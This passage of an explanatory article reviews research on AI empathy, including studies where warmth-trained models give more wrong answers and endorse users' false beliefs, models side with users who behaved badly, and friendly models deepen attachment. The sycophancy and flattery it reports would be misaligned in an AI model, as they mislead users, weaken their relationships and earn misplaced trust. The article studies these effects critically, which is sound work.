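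The less scripted replies also contained more agreement. The study can't show that a natural tone causes agreement, because the groups were small and separate and the rewriting instruction changed several things at once. It does show that removing formulaic sympathy can also change the rest of a reply.

Help desks are a harder case for sympathy, because a customer usually wants a refund or a working router more than understanding. Klein and colleagues' frustration experiments suggest that canned sympathy can calm people for a while. *The AI empathy paradox* (2026), on Michael Inzlicht's website, extends the choice paradox to customers, citing Wenger's studies, but going from bereavement and personal struggles to late parcels is a considerable stretch. In a follow-up to their experiment, Yin and colleagues found that the AI concentrated on emotional support and avoided excessive practical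 suggestions, and they think this helps people feel heard. A help desk that did the same would infuriate customers. A customer-service experiment would need to vary the apology and the remedy separately, since an apology may be welcome with a refund but insulting without one.

### Whether simulated empathy deceives

Some critics would reject a chatbot's caring phrases even if they made people feel heard. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines at MIT, has long argued that a machine can only perform sympathy, because it has no life of its own from which to understand ours. The psychologist Anat Perry puts more weight on effort. A person who listens to someone's troubles shows that they matter by spending time and emotional energy on them, while a chatbot gives up nothing by being kind. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry adds that human empathy also helps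 us predict who will stay close and committed to us, but does so less well once it takes little effort or is automated.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), set aside whether a machine can really empathise and reply that we should judge expressions of empathy by their effect on the recipient. People tire of comforting others and tend to favour their own group, they argue, while an AI can respond patiently to anyone. If more people feel understood as a result, they see that as a real gain. But they add that the user must know the sympathy comes from a machine, because hiding this would be dishonest and manipulative.

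Critics and defenders can therefore agree that an assistant shouldn't pass as a person. The rule is needed because the label experiments found that a false human label makes the same words more comforting, so a company that cared only about ratings would have a reason to hide the source.

The experiments also help with the harder question of whether openly artificial sympathy still deceives. According to the newsletter Mindful AI, Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo. Placebos can relieve pain, but doctors may not lie to patients to get the effect. Wenger's participants still felt heard when they picked the AI deck themselves, so an honest label didn't remove the comfort of a chatbot's reply. This suggests that not all of that comfort depends on a mistaken belief that somebody cared.

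Some of the comfort seems to depend on believing that a person wrote the message, since Rubin's participants felt better when they believed this. The loss of comfort when they thought an AI had written it was greatest for expressions of shared feeling and care. Turkle's objection is strongest for these expressions, because "I feel your pain" is false when a chatbot says it, though a chatbot can still restate someone's problem accurately.

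Users can also forget that a reply was labelled as AI. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. The assistants' uniformly personal, positive and persuasive language appeared to help build trust, but also to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't establish that the language was responsible. Still, telling users once that a reply comes from AI protects them much less after months of sympathetic conversation than during a ten-minute experiment.

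In all four of Wenger's studies, participants rated AI replies as showing more effort than human ones, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on a five-point scale. This is evidence against the idea that people discount AI sympathy because it takes no effort. The researchers aren't sure why participants gave these ratings. Participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may really have seen effort in the writing. The second possibility should also worry defenders of AI empathy, because it would mean that people credited the replies with effort nobody had made, even though they knew a program had written them.

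Perry's argument is better supported on how much people value effort. In Wenger's second study, each additional point of perceived effort went with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, also reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. People seem to value a person's effort more than a machine's, even if they are poor judges of how much effort either has made.

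Perry's idea that empathy predicts commitment could explain why people chose humans despite preferring the AI's replies. But the humans in these experiments were strangers whom the participants would probably never hear from again, so their sympathy predicted almost nothing about commitment. Participants may have chosen them out of a habit that makes sense among friends. Wenger and colleagues consider another explanation possible, that participants disliked relying on AI, as people often do for other kinds of advice. An experiment with participants' friends would test Perry's theory more fairly, though friends' replies would be much harder for the AI to match.

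Wenger suggests in the Penn State interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. For someone upset in the middle of the night, the alternative to a chatbot may be no reply at all, and his studies didn't include that option.

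## Warm models, wrong answers and flattering advice

A reply can make someone feel heard and still be wrong. A person who confides in a chatbot may also ask it whether a symptom is dangerous, and then accuracy matters more than sympathy. Ibrahim and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether training a model to be warmer makes its answers less accurate. All five models they trained made more mistakes on average afterwards. A later study disputes how much of this increase came from warmth, which matters for judging whether caring phrases do any harm by themselves.

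### How the Oxford team made models warmer

The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated. They spread the sample evenly over factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else, to avoid training a model for one kind of task. For the warm rewrites, they instructed GPT-4o to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while preserving every fact, leaving code and quotations alone, and adding little length. They compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals to check that GPT-4o had followed these instructions.

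The instructions called for a friendly tone, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, and closeness, including the word "we" and a manner "suggesting ongoing rapport". The models therefore learned caring phrases, a warm manner and some relationship-seeking together, so the results can't show which of these mattered.

The five fine-tuned models were Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, all five scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, which estimates whether a text is more likely to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer.

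Each warm model and its original then answered questions from four existing sets: 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 that tempt people into common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions reworded to be about a relative, and 125 about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked 235 of the answers. One agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of them and the other on 86%.

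Finally, the researchers added a personal statement to the same questions. The user might say that nothing was going right lately, that they were furious, that they felt close to the model, or that their career depended on the answer. In half of the versions, the user also said they believed a wrong answer. The analysis covered about 440,000 answers in all.

### How many more answers were wrong

Warm models made more errors on all four question sets, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine.

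| What the user wrote | Extra errors, in percentage points | Extra wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 | 74 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 | 119 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 | 110 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 | 121 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. Errors rose by an average of about 60% relative to those rates.

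Sadness widened the gap more than any other single addition. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that warmth makes a model try to please users.

Some of the wrong answers were strange. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), includes an example in which the warm GPT-4o was asked which war had the most casualties without American involvement. It answered that it was special that the user felt comfortable sharing, named the Second World War, and then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. The team's plain-language summary gives the more worrying example of a warm model that was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack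 and replied that coughing can sometimes provide relief.

Only some of the extra errors in the third row of the table are sycophancy, because a warm model also makes more mistakes when the user hasn't suggested an answer. According to the preprint, the gap between warm and original models was 7.6 points without a stated belief and 11 points with one. In 1,000 questions that come with a false belief, a warm model would therefore make about 110 extra errors. About 76 of them would probably have happened anyway, and the other 34 or so reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user. This split is approximate, because some questions, such as whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, already hint at a wrong answer.

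### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

Warm models made an average of 7.43 percentage points more errors, but the paper's abstract and the university's announcement both give figures from the worse results. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, and in the announcement Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

The preprint gives 18 results for each model, covering every kind of personal addition with and without a false belief.

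| Model | Accuracy lost on plain questions | Accuracy lost when the user was sad and mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 points | 15.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 points | 10.2 points |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 points | 27.5 points |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 points | 13.9 points |

About a third of these results show a loss of 10 points or more, nearly all from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The largest loss is 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B, whose accuracy fell from 77% to 49%. Each figure is an average over the four question sets, so the loss on a single set could well have reached 30 points.

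GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models and lost comparatively little accuracy, but its wrong answers to plain questions still rose by about half, from about 82 per 1,000 to 122. Llama-8B is more instructive for developers, because a test on plain questions would have revealed almost no problem.

According to the announcement, warm chatbots were also 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. That is a relative increase. The original models got about a quarter of the questions wrong when the user stated a false belief, so a 40% increase adds about 10 percentage points, close to the 11 in the first table.

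### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, such as erasing knowledge, weakening safety training or shortening replies. Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to rule these out.

On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

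In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the cold models should also have made more of them. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons.

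This is good evidence, but the cold models were fine-tuned too, and the experiment had no comparison models trained on the same conversations with the replies left unchanged. Training on concise, factual replies may prepare a model for quiz questions better than training on ordinary ChatGPT replies, so the cold rewriting could have offset some of the damage that fine-tuning would otherwise have done. GPT-4o's cold version was also trained with a gentler setting than its warm one, because the cold training kept becoming unstable.

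Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) supplied that group in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They repeated the Oxford procedure on a larger scale, using 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and trained three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Three of their tests drew on question sets that the Oxford team also used, covering general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine. The changes below are averages across those three tests.

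| Model | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Both kinds of training lowered scores by about 6 points overall. Warmth made results slightly worse for two models and better for the third. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came from a mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the single questions used in the tests, rather than from warmth.

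This seriously challenges the figure of 7.43 points but doesn't fully replace it. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, so fine-tuning had more opportunity to do damage. They also turned two of the three tests into multiple choice, which leaves little room for a friendly manner to affect the answer, and they had no cold models. Settling the disagreement would take an experiment that trains the same models on warm, cold and untouched replies under identical conditions, and nobody has published one yet.

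Their second experiment also suggests that warmth itself can do some harm. They built a smaller training set that matched the tests more closely and wrote two versions of the replies. One was warm throughout, while the other was direct about mathematics, firm with users who pressed for agreement, and warm only in emotional support. This time, warm training did little or no harm to general knowledge or mathematics in Llama. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true, the warm versions of the three models lost 23, 9 and 13 points, while the versions with a varied tone lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. Uniform warmth did worse than a varied tone in all three models, but the result needs repeating because the test has only 125 questions and its scores swung widely throughout the study. On a separate test of sycophancy, warm training made none of the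 models worse, but all three had sided with the user more than 90% of the time before this training, which left little room for a decline.

The Oxford results for sad users are harder to explain by a mismatch in the training material. The same warm model answered the same questions with and without the sad sentence, and did much worse when it was included. The cold versions of Qwen-32B and Llama-70B did not show this drop. So warmth training probably makes models less reliable with upset users, but its effect on plain questions may be much smaller than 7 points.

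### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested putting their warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of retraining the models. The effects were weaker and less consistent. Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions, but Llama-70B gained 4.4. Qwen's losses grew to about 12 points when the user claimed to be close to the model and stated a false belief.

Shi and colleagues got even more erratic results from the same kind of instruction. GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. Llama-3.1-8B's score on mathematics rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long, detailed prompt led it to reason more carefully, but its score on medical reasoning halved. GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge score didn't fall when the instruction was to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. A company that adjusts its assistant's warmth by instruction might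 therefore make it more accurate, less accurate or neither, and would have to test that model to find out which.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) also found large differences between models. It gave 13 small open models more and less agreeable personas and measured how sycophantic they became. Agreeable personas made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B notably more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on some others. The Oxford team had tested the same Llama model and a larger Qwen 2.5, so its sample may have over-represented susceptible model families. However, agreeable people are by definition inclined to go along with others, so an agreeable persona is closer to sycophancy than a warm manner is.

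### Evidence from newer models

All five Oxford models date from 2024, and leading assistants now make far fewer factual errors. The questions were also artificial, since few people say that everything is going wrong and then ask who led the Scottish National Party in July 2000. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if real messages rarely combine emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question. They add that companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations than the study did, which could make the problem worse.

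They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update as a sign that the trade-off already affects real products, but that update changed several things at once.

None of these studies repeats the Oxford training on a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence is *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight widely used models. A simulated user talked to each model over five messages and five replies, pushing for a preferred answer and reacting to the model's replies. In one of the paper's examples, a team lead, frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects sabotage without evidence and wants help with a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline doesn't prove sabotage.

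Pulipaka and colleagues scored warmth and sycophancy separately, so a model didn't lose marks for sycophancy by being kind. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give way. When told to put accuracy first, they gave way less but became cold and dismissive. This is the Oxford trade-off in reverse, since a push for accuracy reduced warmth. It suggests that current models still don't reliably separate warmth from sycophancy.

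The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They built two versions of each scenario, and when a DeepSeek model failed only one, they kept the one it failed. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

### What flattering advice does to people

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' answers but not how those answers affected readers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that effect in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They looked at conflicts between people, where there is usually no correct answer to check against.

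Researchers measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On everyday advice questions, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

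The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps like these rather than a relative increase, which can't be calculated from the Reddit community's 0%. The community's rate was 0% because the researchers selected only posts that it had condemned.

Two details of the method also limit what the percentages mean. The rates for advice and harmful actions leave out replies that took no explicit side, and in a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies took one. For the Reddit posts, the models had to answer with only a verdict, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This is a fair test of judgement but shows little about how an assistant would phrase its advice. The models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, also date from 2025 or earlier.

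Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog that quotes the letter, reports that Meng regards sycophancy as a "predictable by-product" of how developers train models. In a published reply, Cheng's team conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The concession weakens the claim that models flatter users by an exact amount, but the experiments on people don't depend on that claim.

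These three experiments had 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the poster to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

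| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences, in points on a seven-point scale, between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people presumably already had firm views, but a single conversation still influenced them. In an exploratory analysis of messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read flattering ones.

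Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they also trusted the flattering model more, by 6–8% for its competence and 6–9% for its integrity, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. This is better evidence of misplaced trust than a simple preference for a friendly assistant would be, because the same replies had made people less willing to repair their relationships. Despite the paper's title, it isn't evidence of dependence, since wanting to return after one conversation could equally lead to dependence or to ordinary repeat use.

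The table probably overstates the effect of flattery alone. In the live chats, one version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The second version wasn't neutral, so some of the difference may come from people who softened because a chatbot told them they were wrong, which it would have done even if they had been right. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral comparison but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

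### Testing tone apart from endorsement

The first of these experiments is especially useful because it varied tone separately from endorsement. For each dispute, the researchers prepared a flattering reply and a critical one, then had GPT-4o rewrite both in the voice of a close friend without changing their content. The friendlier versions used phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", which are clear examples of scripted empathy.

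The friendly phrases made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and they did not make the flattering reply more persuasive. Each combination of tone and verdict had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of tone, but endorsement moved people's sense of being right by two points out of seven.

Tone did affect trust a little. When the tone was friendly, the flattering reply had a smaller advantage in people's ratings of how moral and sincere the model was. The earlier version of the paper reports that friendliness on its own raised this kind of trust, which suggests a reason. Kind wording may have made criticism seem better meant. If so, an assistant has good reason to be warm when it has to tell someone they behaved badly.

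The second experiment instead varied whether a reply was labelled as written by an AI. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

Flattery doesn't need a warm tone, either. Stanford's (2026) account of the research describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The Decoder quotes GPT-4o's answer to someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", while the top-voted human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. Neither AI reply contains much sympathy. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment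 flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

### What follows for the stock phrase

The harm in both studies came from the content of the replies. Deleting "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" from a reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine doesn't correct the dose. Cheng's experiment on tone suggests that adding such a sentence to a one-sided verdict doesn't make the verdict much more convincing.

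An assistant normally writes the empathetic phrase before the rest of its answer. A language model produces a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so an opening like "You have every right to be angry" could make the next sentence more likely to take the user's side. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect something similar happened when they trained their models. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, and a model that learns from their writing may learn both habits together. Human raters who reward warmth over correctness could strengthen the link.

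Researchers could test whether a stock phrase causes errors on its own by taking one unmodified model, starting half of its replies with "I hear you", letting it complete all of them, and counting the errors in each half. Neither the Oxford team nor its critics did so. Until somebody does, the main evidence against the phrase itself is its association with the training that produces it.

Removing the phrases is therefore no substitute for checking the answers. A developer could train an assistant to stop saying "I hear you" without making it any less likely to excuse the man who lied to his girlfriend, and the user would have one less reason to suspect flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues' scoring method suggests a better standard for the sympathy itself, because it gives no credit for a generic kind sentence if later replies ignore what the user disclosed. Accuracy tests also need to include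 users who are both sad and mistaken, since Llama-8B passed on plain questions but failed with these users.

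## A month with assistants set to different levels of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to AI models that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. They followed participants for a month because a single conversation can't reveal dependence. People with friendlier models grew more attached to them even as they found them less engaging. By the end, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with less friendly models.

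The study assigned participants at random, so it is much stronger evidence about attachment than a survey of chatbot users. It is weaker evidence about scripted empathy because the friendly models did far more than offer stock phrases.

### How the researchers set the level

Participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model with one of five levels of relationship-seeking, which stayed the same all month. Each level had about 400 people. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their own lives, choosing from topics such as health, careers and relationships, and half to debate UK policy. Also at random, half of all participants got a model with notes on their earlier conversations. About nine in ten participants finished, and drop-out was similar at every level.

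Every participant used the same underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B, which Kirk and colleagues adjusted with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and revises them through a series of layers. A steering vector is an extra list of numbers that researchers add at one of those layers to push the model towards a particular behaviour. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved, so that adding the vector made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely.

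A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the steering vector to add to the model's own numbers. If those numbers are *a* and the vector is *v*, the model continues with *a* + λ*v*. For example, if one of the model's numbers is 2.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, the model continues with 2.2 at λ = +0.5, 1.6 at λ = −1, and the original 2.0 at λ = 0. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 so the researchers could compare different levels of friendliness.

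A written instruction would have been simpler than steering the model, but easier for users to undo. The researchers simulated users who asked a model, partway through a conversation, to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models given only a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model hardly changed. Participants therefore couldn't change their model's assigned manner by asking, though users of an ordinary assistant sometimes can.

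Relationship-seeking is defined by claimed feelings, self-disclosure and personal investment, but the vector also made friendly models joke, show a personality and claim to have lived through things. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated models as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and the models remained coherent.

Kirk and colleagues' main results compare the two friendly levels (λ above zero) with the two cool ones (λ below zero) and leave out the unmodified model. The reported differences are therefore between a friendly assistant and a deliberately impersonal one. The gap between a friendly assistant and an ordinary default is probably smaller.

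### The appeal of friendliness faded

In the first session, participants rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool models rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these changes narrowed the gap by about 7 points.

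Participants didn't find the friendly models more helpful. Over the month, the two groups' helpfulness ratings differed by 0.22 points, well within the margin of error. Friendly conversations improved people's mood slightly more than cool ones, by 2.53 points on average, but this advantage also faded over the month.

The first session most closely resembles the single exchanges that raters judge in preference training. A developer relying on first impressions would have overestimated the friendly models' lasting lead in engagement by a factor of more than two and a half. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is partly why assistants have become so sociable. For the same reason, a reserved assistant may do worse in a short product test than it would with daily users.

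### Attachment grew anyway

Friendly models scored higher on every attachment questionnaire.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Friendly models' lead over cool ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

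Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress". It is a much milder version of what some Replika and ChatGPT users expressed after sudden updates. The reliance score combines how much people wished to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and how much they had used its information or advice. Using good advice is sensible, so a higher score isn't necessarily a bad sign. Feeling more comfortable sharing personal thoughts can also be harmless, unless the system receiving them is malicious.

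Separation distress rose over the month at every level of friendliness, and slightly faster with friendly models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. They were also about to lose a task that paid £12 an hour, but this applied to everyone, so it can't explain the gap between friendly and cool models. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, and more quickly so with friendly models. This differs from a deepening friendship, in which one would expect people to feel better understood as they became sadder to part.

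At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who finished immediately.

Those goodbyes were common with the coldest model as well as with moderately friendly ones. Friendly and cool models therefore didn't differ significantly overall, so the goodbyes shouldn't be credited to friendliness. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other levels.

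Politeness probably explains many of the goodbyes. In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues offered the same choice to 1,506 people who had only one session with a model. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after that one session. Doubling the odds doesn't double the percentage, so the 44% who said goodbye after a month implies that roughly 28% did so to a chatbot they had just met.

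### What people came to believe about the AI

One of the largest effects of friendliness was on how people saw the AI. On a scale from tool to friend, participants placed friendly models 14.48 points closer to "friend", although on average they still saw the AI as more of a tool. Friendliness also increased their belief that AI systems in general are really conscious by 4.93 points. People in the one-session study showed no such shift a month later, so the change seems to require repeated contact.

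Friendly models seemed to remember users better. Among participants whose model had no record of earlier conversations, those with friendly models rated theirs 13.2 points higher for personalisation. This trust was misplaced, since people credited the model with attention it couldn't have given them. Giving models a real memory of earlier conversations did little to increase attachment.

### Wanting without liking

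Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep returning to a machine that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in individual participants. They used daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was to measure liking, and weekly ratings of separation distress to measure wanting. They then sorted participants by whether each measure had risen or fallen over the month.

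| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The largest group liked and wanted the AI more over time, as most people do with something they enjoy. The 23.0% who wanted it more but liked it less showed signs of what the researchers call "dependency formation".

Some of these people would have shown the pattern with any model. To estimate how many showed it because of friendliness, Kirk and colleagues used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must encounter a risk for one extra person to be affected:

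number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the risk − share affected without it)

There was about one extra case for every 23 people who used a friendly model rather than a cool one, or about 4 per 100. Among people who discussed personal matters with a friendly model, there was about one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 per 100, compared with people who discussed politics with a cool one. This larger difference reflects both the model and the topic, since personal conversations raised the risk by themselves.

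Based on the paper's odds ratios, an estimated 25 in 100 people with friendly models wanted the model more while liking it less, compared with 21 in 100 people with cool ones. In the comparison that also varied the topic, the shares were about 27 and 18. Most people who showed this pattern with a friendly model would therefore probably have shown it with a cool one too.

"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. They classified people by the direction of each trend, so the count could include someone who found the model slightly duller by the fourth week and was a little sorry to see it go, which is far milder than compulsive gambling. The evidence for the figure of 23 is borderline. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase in risk, and a test for a change in either direction would have put the result right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The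 evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger.

### Moderate friendliness had the largest effect

More friendliness didn't always produce more attachment. Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = +0.5. At λ = +1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. Someone who would enjoy a model's jokes may be put off when it claims to have had a childhood.

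This reaction gives users some protection against extremely ingratiating assistants, but not against moderately friendly ones. Enjoyment and attachment peaked at the same level of friendliness, so a company could maximize attachment without intending to manipulate anyone, simply by giving users what they enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to 100 prompts written to test for relationship-seeking. They then compared the scores with those of the steered model. The median 2025 model matched a multiplier of 0.28, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.39. Newer models scored higher, by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale.

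The researchers describe this as close to the level with the greatest impact, which slightly overstates it, because 0.28 is only about halfway between the unmodified Llama and the peak. The trial tested no level between 0 and 0.5, so the effect at 0.28 has to be estimated from a curve drawn between them. The figure also predates the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's tone in late 2025 and 2026. The upward trend is a better reason for concern than the median, but nobody has yet shown whether it continued.

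### No gain in emotional or social health

Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Users of the friendly and cool models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was significant. The margins of error were narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely, so the trial gives little support to the claim that a friendly assistant damages a typical adult's mental health within a month.

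People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the personal group looked about the same and the political group slightly better. Kirk and colleagues concluded that talking to an AI about personal troubles may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

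That conclusion is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. People who agree to 20 conversations may differ from those who agree to one, and adjusting for their answers at the start can't remove every difference. The comparison of goodbyes has the same weakness, but the comparisons between friendly and cool models don't, because each study assigned those models at random.

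The participants were also a cross-section of adults rather than people with a mental illness or severe loneliness. The effect could be much larger in a few vulnerable people even if the average is small. Because the researchers fixed the schedule, the trial can't show whether friendliness leads people to use an assistant for longer, which is one of the main ways it might cause dependence outside an experiment.

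### Friendliness or agreement?

None of the models in the trial offered stock phrases without the rest of the friendly behaviour. A reader has to believe much less to accept "That sounds really hard" than to accept a claim that the assistant has suffered the same thing. Removing such phrases might not reduce attachment at all if the assistant still claimed to have feelings, and removing those claims might eliminate most of the attachment even if the phrases stayed. The trial is compatible with either result.

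Agreement is another possible cause. When the researchers tested the steered model for sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. Participants never used settings quite that extreme, but the score rose steadily across the range, so the friendly models in the trial probably agreed with people more.

Some of the Oxford researchers who had trained models to be warm later ran an experiment that helps separate the two. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave every version of their AI the same instructions on tone and varied only how it responded to people's views. One version agreed, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with one of these versions or had no AI.

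The sycophantic version made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. People with the neutral version clearly preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic version narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the AI came close to matching the understanding people got from those around them.

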